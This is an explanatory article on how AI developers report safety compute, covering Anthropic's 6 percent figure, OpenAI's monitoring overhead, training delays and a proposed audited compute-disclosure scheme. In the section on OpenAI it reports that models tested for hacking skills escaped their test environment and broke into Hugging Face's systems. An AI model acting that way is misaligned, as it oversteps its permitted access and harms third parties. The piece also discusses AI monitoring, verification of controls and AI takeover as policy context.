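On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development compute that went to safety work, a kind of figure that the Future of Life Institute's index lacks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the share was about 6 percent in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, and about 12 percent in research that AI itself carried out. OpenAI had said in August that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute costs. In September Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved from training to safety.

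These numbers are percentages of different things, and a company could raise one while lowering another. OpenAI may seem to be ahead at first glance, but the numbers can't be compared directly.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how much of the company's research is done by AI and how closely the company oversees its AI agents. The figure is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

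Dean and Larsen, who propose regular public reports on compute, give an example of how much this choice matters. Their hypothetical developer uses 68 percent of its compute for research and development, including 4 percent of all compute for work with little effect on capabilities. Another 4 percent runs safeguard classifiers, programs that watch for misuse. If both count as safety, the developer could truthfully report 4 percent of all compute for the research alone, about 6 percent of research and development compute for the same work, or 8 percent of all compute for the research and classifiers together.

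When research advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities research, and it called its figures conservative for that reason, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For example, training a model to admit when it is unsure makes users less likely to act on a wrong answer and also improves the product. Anthropic would count this work as capabilities research if it judged the two benefits equal, and presumably as safety research if it judged the safety benefit somewhat larger. Dean and Larsen would call it capabilities research either way, because they apply that label to anything that makes models more able. Under their rule, Anthropic's safety share might well be below 6 percent, so the figure is conservative only compared with rules that count more work as safety than Anthropic's does.

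The 12 percent figure applies only to research that AI carries out, while the 6 percent presumably covers all research, so 12 percent isn't the top of a range. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the research compute, and safety took 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest, safety's overall share would be 6 percent. Whatever fraction of the compute AI-driven research used, the two figures would mean that Anthropic's safety work relies on AI about twice as heavily as its research as a whole does.

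In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg the same week, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". The figure was a share of research compute, not of all compute, and it covered safety work in general, not just monitoring. A reader who remembered OpenAI's 20 percent for safety monitoring would naturally have thought that the two companies were reporting the same thing and that OpenAI was spending two or three times as much.

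A figure from a single week can also be misleading, because large training runs start and stop. At Tamarind, the invented company, safety work uses 5 million of the 55 million chip-hours spent on research each month, or 9 percent. If Tamarind postpones a training run that needs 25 million hours and uses the chips to serve customers instead, the safety share rises to 17 percent even though the company does no more safety work. Anthropic has since postponed a training run, so its next figure could rise for the same reason.

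July was also two months before Amodei called for a slowdown, and Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. The 6 percent is best read as a baseline for later comparisons. It is lower than Amodei's language might have suggested, since Amodei (2026) had written days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to the risks of AI. The two statements are compatible because "efforts" could include staff time and advocacy for regulation. Safety researchers may also need fewer chips each than colleagues who train large models, so a small share of compute could support a much larger share of the staff.

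### OpenAI's two percentages

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. On 18 August, OpenAI said that in response it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold and started a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this.

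The amount of compute used for monitoring therefore depends on how much work the system covers. Monitoring adds the equivalent of 2 percent of OpenAI's total compute if the covered work takes a tenth of that total, and 10 percent if it takes half.

The figure happens to match OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but that pledge was for aligning superintelligence, not for monitoring current models for dangerous behaviour. Such monitoring would count under Altman's looser 2024 restatement of the pledge.

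Chen's 5 to 10 percent is an increase in safety's share of OpenAI's compute, so the total share depends on what it was before the move. If it was 2 percent, it would rise to 7 to 12 percent, and if it was 10 percent, it would rise to 15 to 20 percent. The amount also depends on whether the percentage is of training compute or of all compute, which is larger.

The two OpenAI figures may also overlap, because the chips that run the new monitoring could be some of those moved from training to safety. Monitoring a quarter to a half of OpenAI's compute would be enough to account for Chen's whole range, so adding the two figures could count the same chips twice.

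Applying all three percentages to Tamarind, with its 100 million chip-hours a month, shows why they can't be ranked.

| Figure | Percentage of what | Tamarind's equivalent, in millions of chip-hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% (July) | Research compute | 3.3 in total |
| OpenAI, about 20% (August) | Compute for the work that monitoring covers | 2 extra if it covers 10 million hours; 10 extra if it covers all capabilities research |
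| OpenAI, 5 to 10% (September) | Capabilities compute, or all compute | 2.5 to 5 moved, or 5 to 10 moved |

OpenAI's 20 percent could be the smallest amount in the table or equal the largest. Even the hours are not fully comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers all its safety research, while both of OpenAI's figures cover only additions.

### Delays as a form of spending

Anthropic's next announcement was about time and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said the company would begin pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if safety progress by January didn't satisfy the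 company. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August, when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic had said it saw no need to slow down.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay would now lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay at the old pace. But Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model, and its researchers can presumably keep improving their methods while they wait, so the finished model may end up less than six weeks behind where it would have been.

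OpenAI's two-week pause in August was shorter, but it interrupted training on models closer to release, so the two delays may not be comparable week for week. The cost of each also depends on what the company does with the chips and researchers in the meantime.

Anthropic's share price is little help in estimating that cost. The company had been listed for only eleven days when Amodei published his essay, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. But a major stock index added the company at that day's close, so some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

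Outsiders also have little means of confirming the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November plan or will see training start. It also cites better evidence that some delay happened. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would expose the company to legal action. The prospectus supports the claim of a delay longer than a month, but the public has only Amodei's word for the January start and for the standard the safety work has to meet.

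The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the end of November, which weakens the idea that it was a new sacrifice at that point. In the meantime, Anthropic released updated versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

Amodei has cited another delay as evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety. In October he wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. A developer that delays a release loses sales, but the delay doesn't by itself stop it from using the model internally to build the next one.

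Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Researchers working on alignment, security and safety can use the model immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The rule sets progress back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10 percent more productive, they lose about a day and a half of work during a two-week wait and about nine days during a 90-day wait. The loss would be much larger if a new model could do research that its predecessor couldn't do at all, which is the case Amodei is worried about.

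The exemption, like the 6 percent figure, depends on how Anthropic separates safety research from capabilities research. A team whose project helps equally with both has to wait if Anthropic treats mixed work as capabilities research, as it does for the 6 percent, but can use the new model from the first day if Anthropic applies a looser rule. Dean and Larsen think compute logs could help an auditor verify this kind of wait, though the auditor would still have to decide which projects were exempt.

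### Counting people

By the time of the November essay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that trained or ran its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Each reassignment adds a person to safety work and takes one away from capabilities research, whereas hiring 100 new safety researchers would not have slowed capabilities research.

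However, a count of reassigned staff doesn't show how much a safety department grew in proportion to its size. A hundred people could double a small department or add a few percent to a large one. They could also return to their old teams once training starts in January, and some of them will do work that Anthropic would want for commercial reasons anyway. For example, the company has built highly restricted computing clusters to prevent theft of its model weights, and these also protect the trade secrets behind its models. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to fix security issues in its internal systems, where it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000. That number is also a poor measure of effort because it counts serious and trivial issues equally.

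Safety staffing had already drawn criticism in March, when Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Working from what she described as a rough estimate, she called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a reply.

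The closest figure from Anthropic is a count of teams from November 2025, when CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that about 60 research teams at the company were identifying threats, building safeguards and studying the economic effects of AI. If those teams had five members each, Anthropic alone would have 300 people, roughly a planeload. Olson's estimate could therefore be too low for the industry, or it could be fair if most of those teams were tiny or if economists don't count as safety staff. If she was about right, the transfer of more than 100 people in November was a large increase.

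Headcounts also exclude the growing part of the work that AI agents do. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. A small team that gets enough compute to run many agents may accomplish more than a large team without them.

### Nvidia's $50 million

Nvidia, the chipmaker, has promised $50 million a year in computing for safety research in the United Kingdom. Researchers will receive chip time, so the amount they get depends on the hourly price Nvidia sets. At $2.50 an hour, $50 million would buy 20 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 2,300 chips constantly. At $5 an hour, it would buy half as much. Computing normally costs the supplier less than its market price, so Nvidia may be giving up considerably less than $50 million.

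If the price of computing keeps falling, Nvidia's $50 million should buy more of it each year, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fixed amount of compute. Nvidia's money will still shrink relative to the industry's spending, which is growing quickly.

Nvidia's pledge is in one respect easier to check than anything Anthropic or OpenAI announced, because the researchers it is meant to benefit work outside the company. They will know whether they receive the computing power, and they have good reason to complain if they don't.

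### What outsiders have checked

No outsider seems to have published a check of Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent figures or of OpenAI's two figures. The company is also the only source for the staff moves and the January start date.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the independent research group estimates the compute that five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use for research and for running their models. The estimates cover all the chips a developer uses, including those it rents. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's research compute by 6 percent would give a rough figure for the compute Anthropic uses for safety, but only Anthropic has measured that 6 percent share.

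Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They may not get that much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the developers with letting evaluators in but says they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

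A developer can limit what outsiders publish even after giving them access to internal information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The assessment does not cover how the company divides its compute. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

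A compute breakdown would raise the same problem, because competitors could see from the chip-hours spent on each project which methods Anthropic considered most promising. An auditor might be allowed to confirm the 6 percent figure but not to publish the breakdown, and without it other researchers couldn't check whether some of the work counted as safety was really capabilities research.

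## A proposal for audited disclosures of compute use

To confirm a figure like Anthropic's 6 percent, an auditor would need records of how the company used all its chips. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a way to keep and check such records. A company would regularly report how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would verify the report. The group calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD.

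Lifland argued for the idea on 10 November, and his colleagues Dean and Larsen published a method a week later. In their version, the company logs all the work its chips do, classifies it, and publishes the totals, which the auditor then verifies. Dean and Larsen chose to publish quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

The group designed VCAD to support pacing, its term for slowing the development of more capable AI. But a company that had pledged only to spend more on safety would need the same numbers to prove that it had kept its pledge.

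Lifland argues that almost any rule meant to slow AI research depends on such records, even a rule that doesn't mention compute. One example is a waiting period, like Anthropic's 14 days, before a company may use a new model in its own research. An auditor would have to make sure that no internal job was running the model and that researchers weren't getting the same help through the company's public service or a rival's.

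He also gives a reason to log small experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delays only the training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, which accumulate unused until training resumes. The company could then apply them all at once and produce a sudden jump in ability.

### What the company logs

Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job, giving the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also identify the code and datasets. Entries for customer use would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the company later used the exchange for training. Entries for monitoring jobs would identify the work being monitored. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of the database, one entry lists a research job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with an employee's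 name, a training script and a dataset.

AI agents now start many of these jobs themselves, so a research entry also identifies the agent that launched the job and any further jobs and agents that the job started. An auditor could use these links to trace an experiment back through several agents to the person who started them.

The log would have gaps because some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data. For those customers, the log would show how much text a model processed but not the text itself, so the auditor would have less evidence that the work was really for a customer.

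### Converting different chips to one unit

An hour on a new chip can provide as much compute as several hours on an old one, so the company can't simply add up the hours. Dean and Larsen suggest converting them into a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", based on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a newer chip counts as three H100s, 1,000 hours on it become 3,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The right ratio depends on the job. Training a large model depends heavily on a chip's arithmetic speed, while running a model through a long task depends more on the chip's memory and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for both memory and data exchange speed. On that index, one Nvidia GB300 chip is worth eight older H200s, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов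 выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), but its lead in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

Suppose Tamarind uses 8 million H200-hours for capabilities research and 1 million GB300-hours to serve customers. If a GB300 counts as eight H200s, research takes 50 percent of the compute. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H200s, as it might on a measure of arithmetic speed, research takes 76 percent. A company that wanted to look restrained by reporting a smaller research share would choose the higher ratio if its newest chips served customers, and the lower one if they did research.

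Testing the chips doesn't fully solve the problem, because the results vary with the software and the model. When Epoch AI ran the model Kimi K3 on a GB300, the chip handled about half as much work as the index had predicted.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios. Readers could then spot an odd ratio, but they couldn't recalculate the shares without also knowing which chips did which work. An auditor could report the shares under two different ratios, which would show how much the choice of ratio affects them without revealing where each type of chip is used.

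### Why mixed work counts as capabilities research

Once the compute hours are converted to a single unit, AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research. The category also includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering data, and running models to support any of these.

The rule is strict because the disclosure is meant to show how much effort goes into making AI more capable. A training method that improves a model's planning makes the model more capable, whether the team wanted a safer model or a better product. The rule also makes it harder to relabel product work as safety research, which Tamarind could do under a looser rule.

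The drawback is that a company gets no credit for mixed work, some of which may be very valuable for safety. So a low figure for other research isn't, by itself, good evidence that a company neglects safety.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company.

| Use of compute | What it covers | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Research and training that make models more able | 64% |
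| Other research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Serving customers | Running models for outside users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Exchanges with users that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

When a company trains on its customers' exchanges, the compute that produced them both served customers and generated training data. Dean and Larsen count this easily overlooked 2 percent as capabilities compute, which raises that category's share from 64 to 66 percent.

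The table also shows how this company could report the same research as either 4 percent of its total compute or 6 percent of its research compute. All research together takes 68 percent of its compute (64 plus 4), and 4 divided by 68 is 5.9 percent.

Idle compute is the hardest share to check, since a chip that is switched off leaves no entry in a log. If Tamarind reported 7 percent of its 100 million monthly chip-hours as idle but secretly used them, the error would be 7 million chip-hours, more than the 5 million it uses for safety research. Electricity records would help, because a chip draws much less power when it is idle.

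### Sampling 30 projects

Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks. It would give the shares, explain the method behind them, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe, say, 30 projects from the research that the company says has little effect on capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses.

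Suppose 10 percent of the compute with that label really went to capabilities research. Each draw then has a 90 percent chance of landing on a correctly labelled project. The chance that all 30 do is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent, so the sample has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent of the compute is mislabelled, that chance falls to about 45 percent.

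Splitting a mislabelled project into smaller pieces wouldn't hide it. If Tamarind's 5 million hours of safety research included one mislabelled project of 500,000 hours, each draw would have a 10 percent chance of hitting it. The chance of hitting some part of the project would be the same if Tamarind divided it into 100 parts of 5,000 hours.

These figures hold only if the auditor has the complete list of projects and controls the random draw, and the company can't change a project's description once it has been drawn. The auditor must also recognise every mislabelled project in the sample, which is difficult because it requires understanding frontier research well enough to see that a project presented as safety work would also make models more capable. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the auditor recognises only half of the mislabelled projects.

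| Share of the compute that is mislabelled | Chance of a catch if the auditor recognises every case | Chance of a catch if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 14% |

Repeated reports make mislabelled compute more likely to be found. Four reports would cover two months and 120 draws, and if 2 percent of the compute stayed mislabelled throughout, a perfect auditor would have a 91 percent chance of finding some of it. The extra draws would help an imperfect auditor less than this calculation implies, because an auditor who had misjudged a project once would probably misjudge it again.

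After 30 draws with no mislabelled project, even an auditor who makes no mistakes could say with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 10 percent of the compute was mislabelled. Lowering that limit to 2 percent would require about 150 draws with no mislabelled project.

In the example company, these errors hardly matter. Ten percent of the other research is only 0.4 percent of all compute, compared with 64 percent for capabilities research. The same error would matter more at a company that had agreed to cap its capabilities compute. In Dean and Larsen's example of such a company, capabilities research takes 19 percent of compute and other research takes 11 percent. If a tenth of that other research were mislabelled capabilities research, the company would be doing almost 6 percent more capabilities research than it reported.

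### What happens under pressure

Sampling can only catch false labels on logged work. A company could also leave compute out of the log or record false details about a job. Lifland's two requirements for an audit, that the visible compute matches the claim and that there is no hidden compute, cover all three problems, but the auditor needs different evidence for each.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that has agreed to slow down and believes its rivals are cheating has much more reason to hide work than one that merely publishes its compute shares. Even without lying, staff under pressure to meet a target can interpret each borderline case in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen therefore want every report to state that the company isn't doing capabilities research on outside compute or under another label,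 which would prevent the executive who signs the statement from later claiming not to have been asked.

They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 64 percent for capabilities research might be using 70, which would change little, but one that reported 20 percent might be using 26, nearly a third more than it claimed. No developer seems to have published a VCAD yet, so the estimate remains untested.

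The pressure to report honestly depends on the penalty for a false report. Dean and Larsen's plan to move the figures into financial disclosures is well timed. In October, the enforcement director of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, said the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The SEC is concerned with information that matters to investors. How a company divides its compute plausibly qualifies, because it affects both current sales and when the next model arrives.

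Past penalties have been small. In 2024 two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their use of AI, an amount that a frontier developer would barely notice. The threat of liability may be more useful before the figures are published. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who might be liable for them would order internal checks first. Those checks could catch a conspiracy among staff that the leaders didn't know about, but not deception by the leaders themselves.

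### Checks that don't rely on the company's word

A separate line of research tries to make claims about computing provable, so that nobody has to trust the company's logs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Amodo would like to make it provable, for example, that a given set of chips is only running existing models, not training new ones.

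Compute is appealing partly because people can measure it physically. The United Nations brief says a verifier could examine operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* adds that data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside, so an agreement could oblige their owners to hand over logs. A further step would be chips that use cryptography to confirm what they did without revealing the details.

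How much of this is necessary depends on who might cheat. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concluded that government-backed auditors working inside the companies should be enough for rules within one country. Software tools could strengthen the checks. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed record of the code it ran. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. To defeat these tools, a company would probably have to physically tamper with its own data centres, which the group thinks is unlikely.

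A government could do that, so agreements between rival states need checks on the hardware, such as devices that record the traffic between machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements of this kind and argues that their political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell that the others are complying. The technology is still at an early stage. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that operators could add to existing data centres without exposing their secrets, but it is a working draft whose author invites engineers to point out mistakes.

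A developer could evade a rule by splitting or altering a large job so that it no longer looks like the kind the rule covers. This may be easier to detect than it sounds. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist worked out a way to detect it using information that a cloud provider could realistically have. That would be useful for VCAD because developers rent many of their chips, so an auditor could compare the provider's records with the developer's own.

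None of these methods can show what a computation was for. Experiments to make a model more honest and experiments to make it better at programming can use the same chips, for the same time, with almost the same code. The chips also do much the same thing when a model helps a customer as when it helps design its successor. Technical checks are therefore best at finding hidden compute and false entries in the log, while a person who understands the research still has to check the labels.

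### Trade secrets

Giving an auditor more access also increases what the company could lose. *Proving the Negative* compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven, partly because every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests. War on the Rocks expects a similar problem with AI, since each additional check may expose something valuable, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that opponents can use to demand more checks.

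VCAD limits the exposure fairly well. The public would see a few percentages and descriptions of the sampled projects, and only the auditor would see the rest. The sampled projects all come from research that supposedly does little for capabilities, so describing them should reveal few of the methods that rivals most want. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, as long as someone outside the company verifies the records. A company that didn't publish would lose some of the benefit, though, because its rivals would have to trust the auditor's verdict without seeing the numbers behind it.

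The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as assistant auditors, since people can shut them down and wipe their memories after an inspection. But a developer and its critics would have to agree on which model to use. The developer would be unlikely to let a rival's model read its code, and the critics would have little reason to trust a model the developer had trained.

### Cost

Dean and Larsen's sample would require the auditor to examine 30 projects every two weeks, or 780 a year. If each project took an expert two days, about seven full-time experts could do the work. A complete audit would need more staff to check the log and look for hidden compute, but it should still cost little compared with the chips. At $2.50 an hour, Tamarind's 100 million chip-hours a month would be worth $3 billion a year, so even a $30 million audit would add only 1 percent.

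At least one developer is already planning to spend on this scale. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand independent assessment of AI, and that its partner, the consulting firm Accenture, will contribute another $1 billion. None of that money is specifically for compute audits.

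Skilled auditors may be harder to find than money. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger problem for testing what a model can do than for counting chip-hours, but it also makes research harder to classify, because new techniques keep creating borderline cases.

The burden would also fall unevenly if disclosure stayed voluntary. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support more transparency and faster work on verification, but want any measure to be worthwhile even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. VCAD does well on the first test because it doesn't stop any research, but worse on the second, because a careful developer that opened its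 records alone would pay for the audit and show rivals its priorities while learning nothing about theirs.

### Definitions

Critics can also object that an audit can't be more precise than its categories. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats the common argument that rules should be based on compute because it is quantifiable and outsiders can verify it. This is true of the total compute that goes into a model, because chip-hours are counted the same way whatever the developer hoped to achieve. VCAD also depends on the effects of the work, which are a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors could report different shares from the same logs.

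Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but they argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as compute counted outside it can't be used to make models much more capable. Even a somewhat arbitrary boundary can be informative if the company keeps it fixed. If the share reported for other research rose from 4 to 8 percent under the same rules and auditor, the company's use of compute probably changed, even if critics would put both figures lower.

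That defence works less well when a company has promised a particular share, because then how it classifies each borderline project can determine whether it has kept its promise. In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid most of these classification decisions. A company would publish the code and results of everything it counted as safety research. It could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would have little reason to, because it would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with all its competitors. The auditor would only need to check that the company had published the work.

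The drawback is that good safety research often uses the same code as a company's best models, and the company won't want to publish that code. If researchers switch to simpler code to protect the company's secrets, their results may not apply to the models people use. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditor for further exceptions case by case.

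## Proposals for how much each company should pledge

People outside the companies have proposed three kinds of formula for how much a company should pledge to safety: a flat share of its research budget, a share that takes effect once AI reaches a set level of ability, and a cap on capabilities research. There are also good arguments for a share that rises with a company's size or lead, but nobody seems to have published such a formula for safety compute.

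Three invented companies illustrate how differently these formulas would work. Tamarind has 100 units of compute, Juniper has 40 and Sorrel has 10, where a unit is a million chip-hours a month. Each uses half its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In a thorough test, their best models would score 207, 203 and 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

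### A third of the research budget

Writing in the journal Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites their call and OpenAI's 20 percent pledge as forerunners of today's proposals about compute.

If "budget" means research compute, Tamarind would owe 18.3 of its 55 units, up from 5. Anthropic's reported 6 percent is less than a fifth of that share. But a budget is money, and much of it pays for staff, so a company could meet part of the target by hiring safety researchers who use few chips. "Ethical use" is also broad enough to include work on bias, which does little to keep a powerful model under control.

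A flat share requires no test of what a model can do, so a company gains nothing by underrating its models. It also takes the same fraction from every company, so it doesn't change which ones are ahead. The drawback is that the fraction doesn't depend on how dangerous a company's models are. Sorrel, whose model is well behind, would owe the same third as Tamarind, and Tamarind's share wouldn't rise after a breakthrough.

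Sorrel's third would be only 1.8 units, perhaps too little for a serious research programme. The AI Futures Project, whose August proposal includes a minimum safety share, would let companies donate the compute to outside safety non-profits instead, which would suit a company like Sorrel.

### 25 percent of compute by 205 points

ptd wants companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points on the ECI, and progressively more after that. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work at about 210. ptd admits that asking for only 25 percent so close to that point "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that hold research compute below 20 percent, but considers it achievable and a useful precedent for stricter rules.

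Both of the proposal's numbers come from comparisons with nuclear power. ptd bases the 25 percent on estimates that at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost often goes to safety. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which did $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd puts the strongest public model at the time of the hack at 169 points, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points because a doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete used to correspond to 5 points. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the Binance range, to $700 billion takes a little over seven doublings, or about 36 points, which added to 169 gives 205.

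ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the trigger depends on it. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same calculation would give 191. If it doubled every 10, it would give 242.

The nuclear comparison has a more serious problem with timing. A plant's owner pays for the containment building before the reactor starts, to prevent an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. ptd's formula would require a similar share only once AI could do that much damage. If the comparison holds, companies should be spending 25 percent well before 205.

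The two percentages also measure different things. A plant's capital cost is a one-time expense for a building that should run for decades, whereas a developer uses compute every month. Most of a plant's safety spending goes to equipment that protects against accidents engineers already understand. The closest equivalents at an AI company are security, monitoring and classifiers that detect misuse. The classifiers take 4 percent of compute in Dean and Larsen's invented example. Safety research has to find ways to prevent failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent, and the cost of a plant's safety equipment is poor evidence of how much that research will require.

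Nuclear engineers design a plant to meet a safety standard and spend whatever that takes, rather than aiming for 25 percent. If a new design met the same standard for 15 percent, it would be an improvement. A pledge of 25 percent of compute sets no such standard, so a company could use the full amount and still be unsafe.

None of this shows that 25 percent is too high or too low. ptd's better argument is that companies might actually agree to it.

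### When models would reach 205

Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at about 167 in September 2026, slightly below the 169 that ptd uses. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate it would reach 205 around spring 2029.

Recent news makes an earlier date more plausible. In August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, according to IFP, the think tank that suggested an "if-then" rule for moving resources. By early November, Anthropic had warned investors that it might imminently meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic followed, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier. The baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now includes an intelligence explosion in 2027, a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an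 ever faster rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but thinks some people are wrong to treat it as the baseline.

If the index started rising by 30 points a year, double the current rate, it would reach 205 around the end of 2027. The time between the trigger at 205 and the danger at 210 would also shrink from four months to two. A company that waited until 205 to start moving compute would therefore have very little time to use it.

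This uncertainty about dates is also a reason to use a trigger. IFP suggests that people who disagree about slowing down often disagree about how fast AI will improve, so a concrete threshold might let them compromise. Someone who expects progress to stall well below 205 can easily support the pledge, because they think companies will never have to pay it.

### A cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen would limit the dangerous activity, capabilities research, to a set share of a company's compute, and they say much less about safety spending. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

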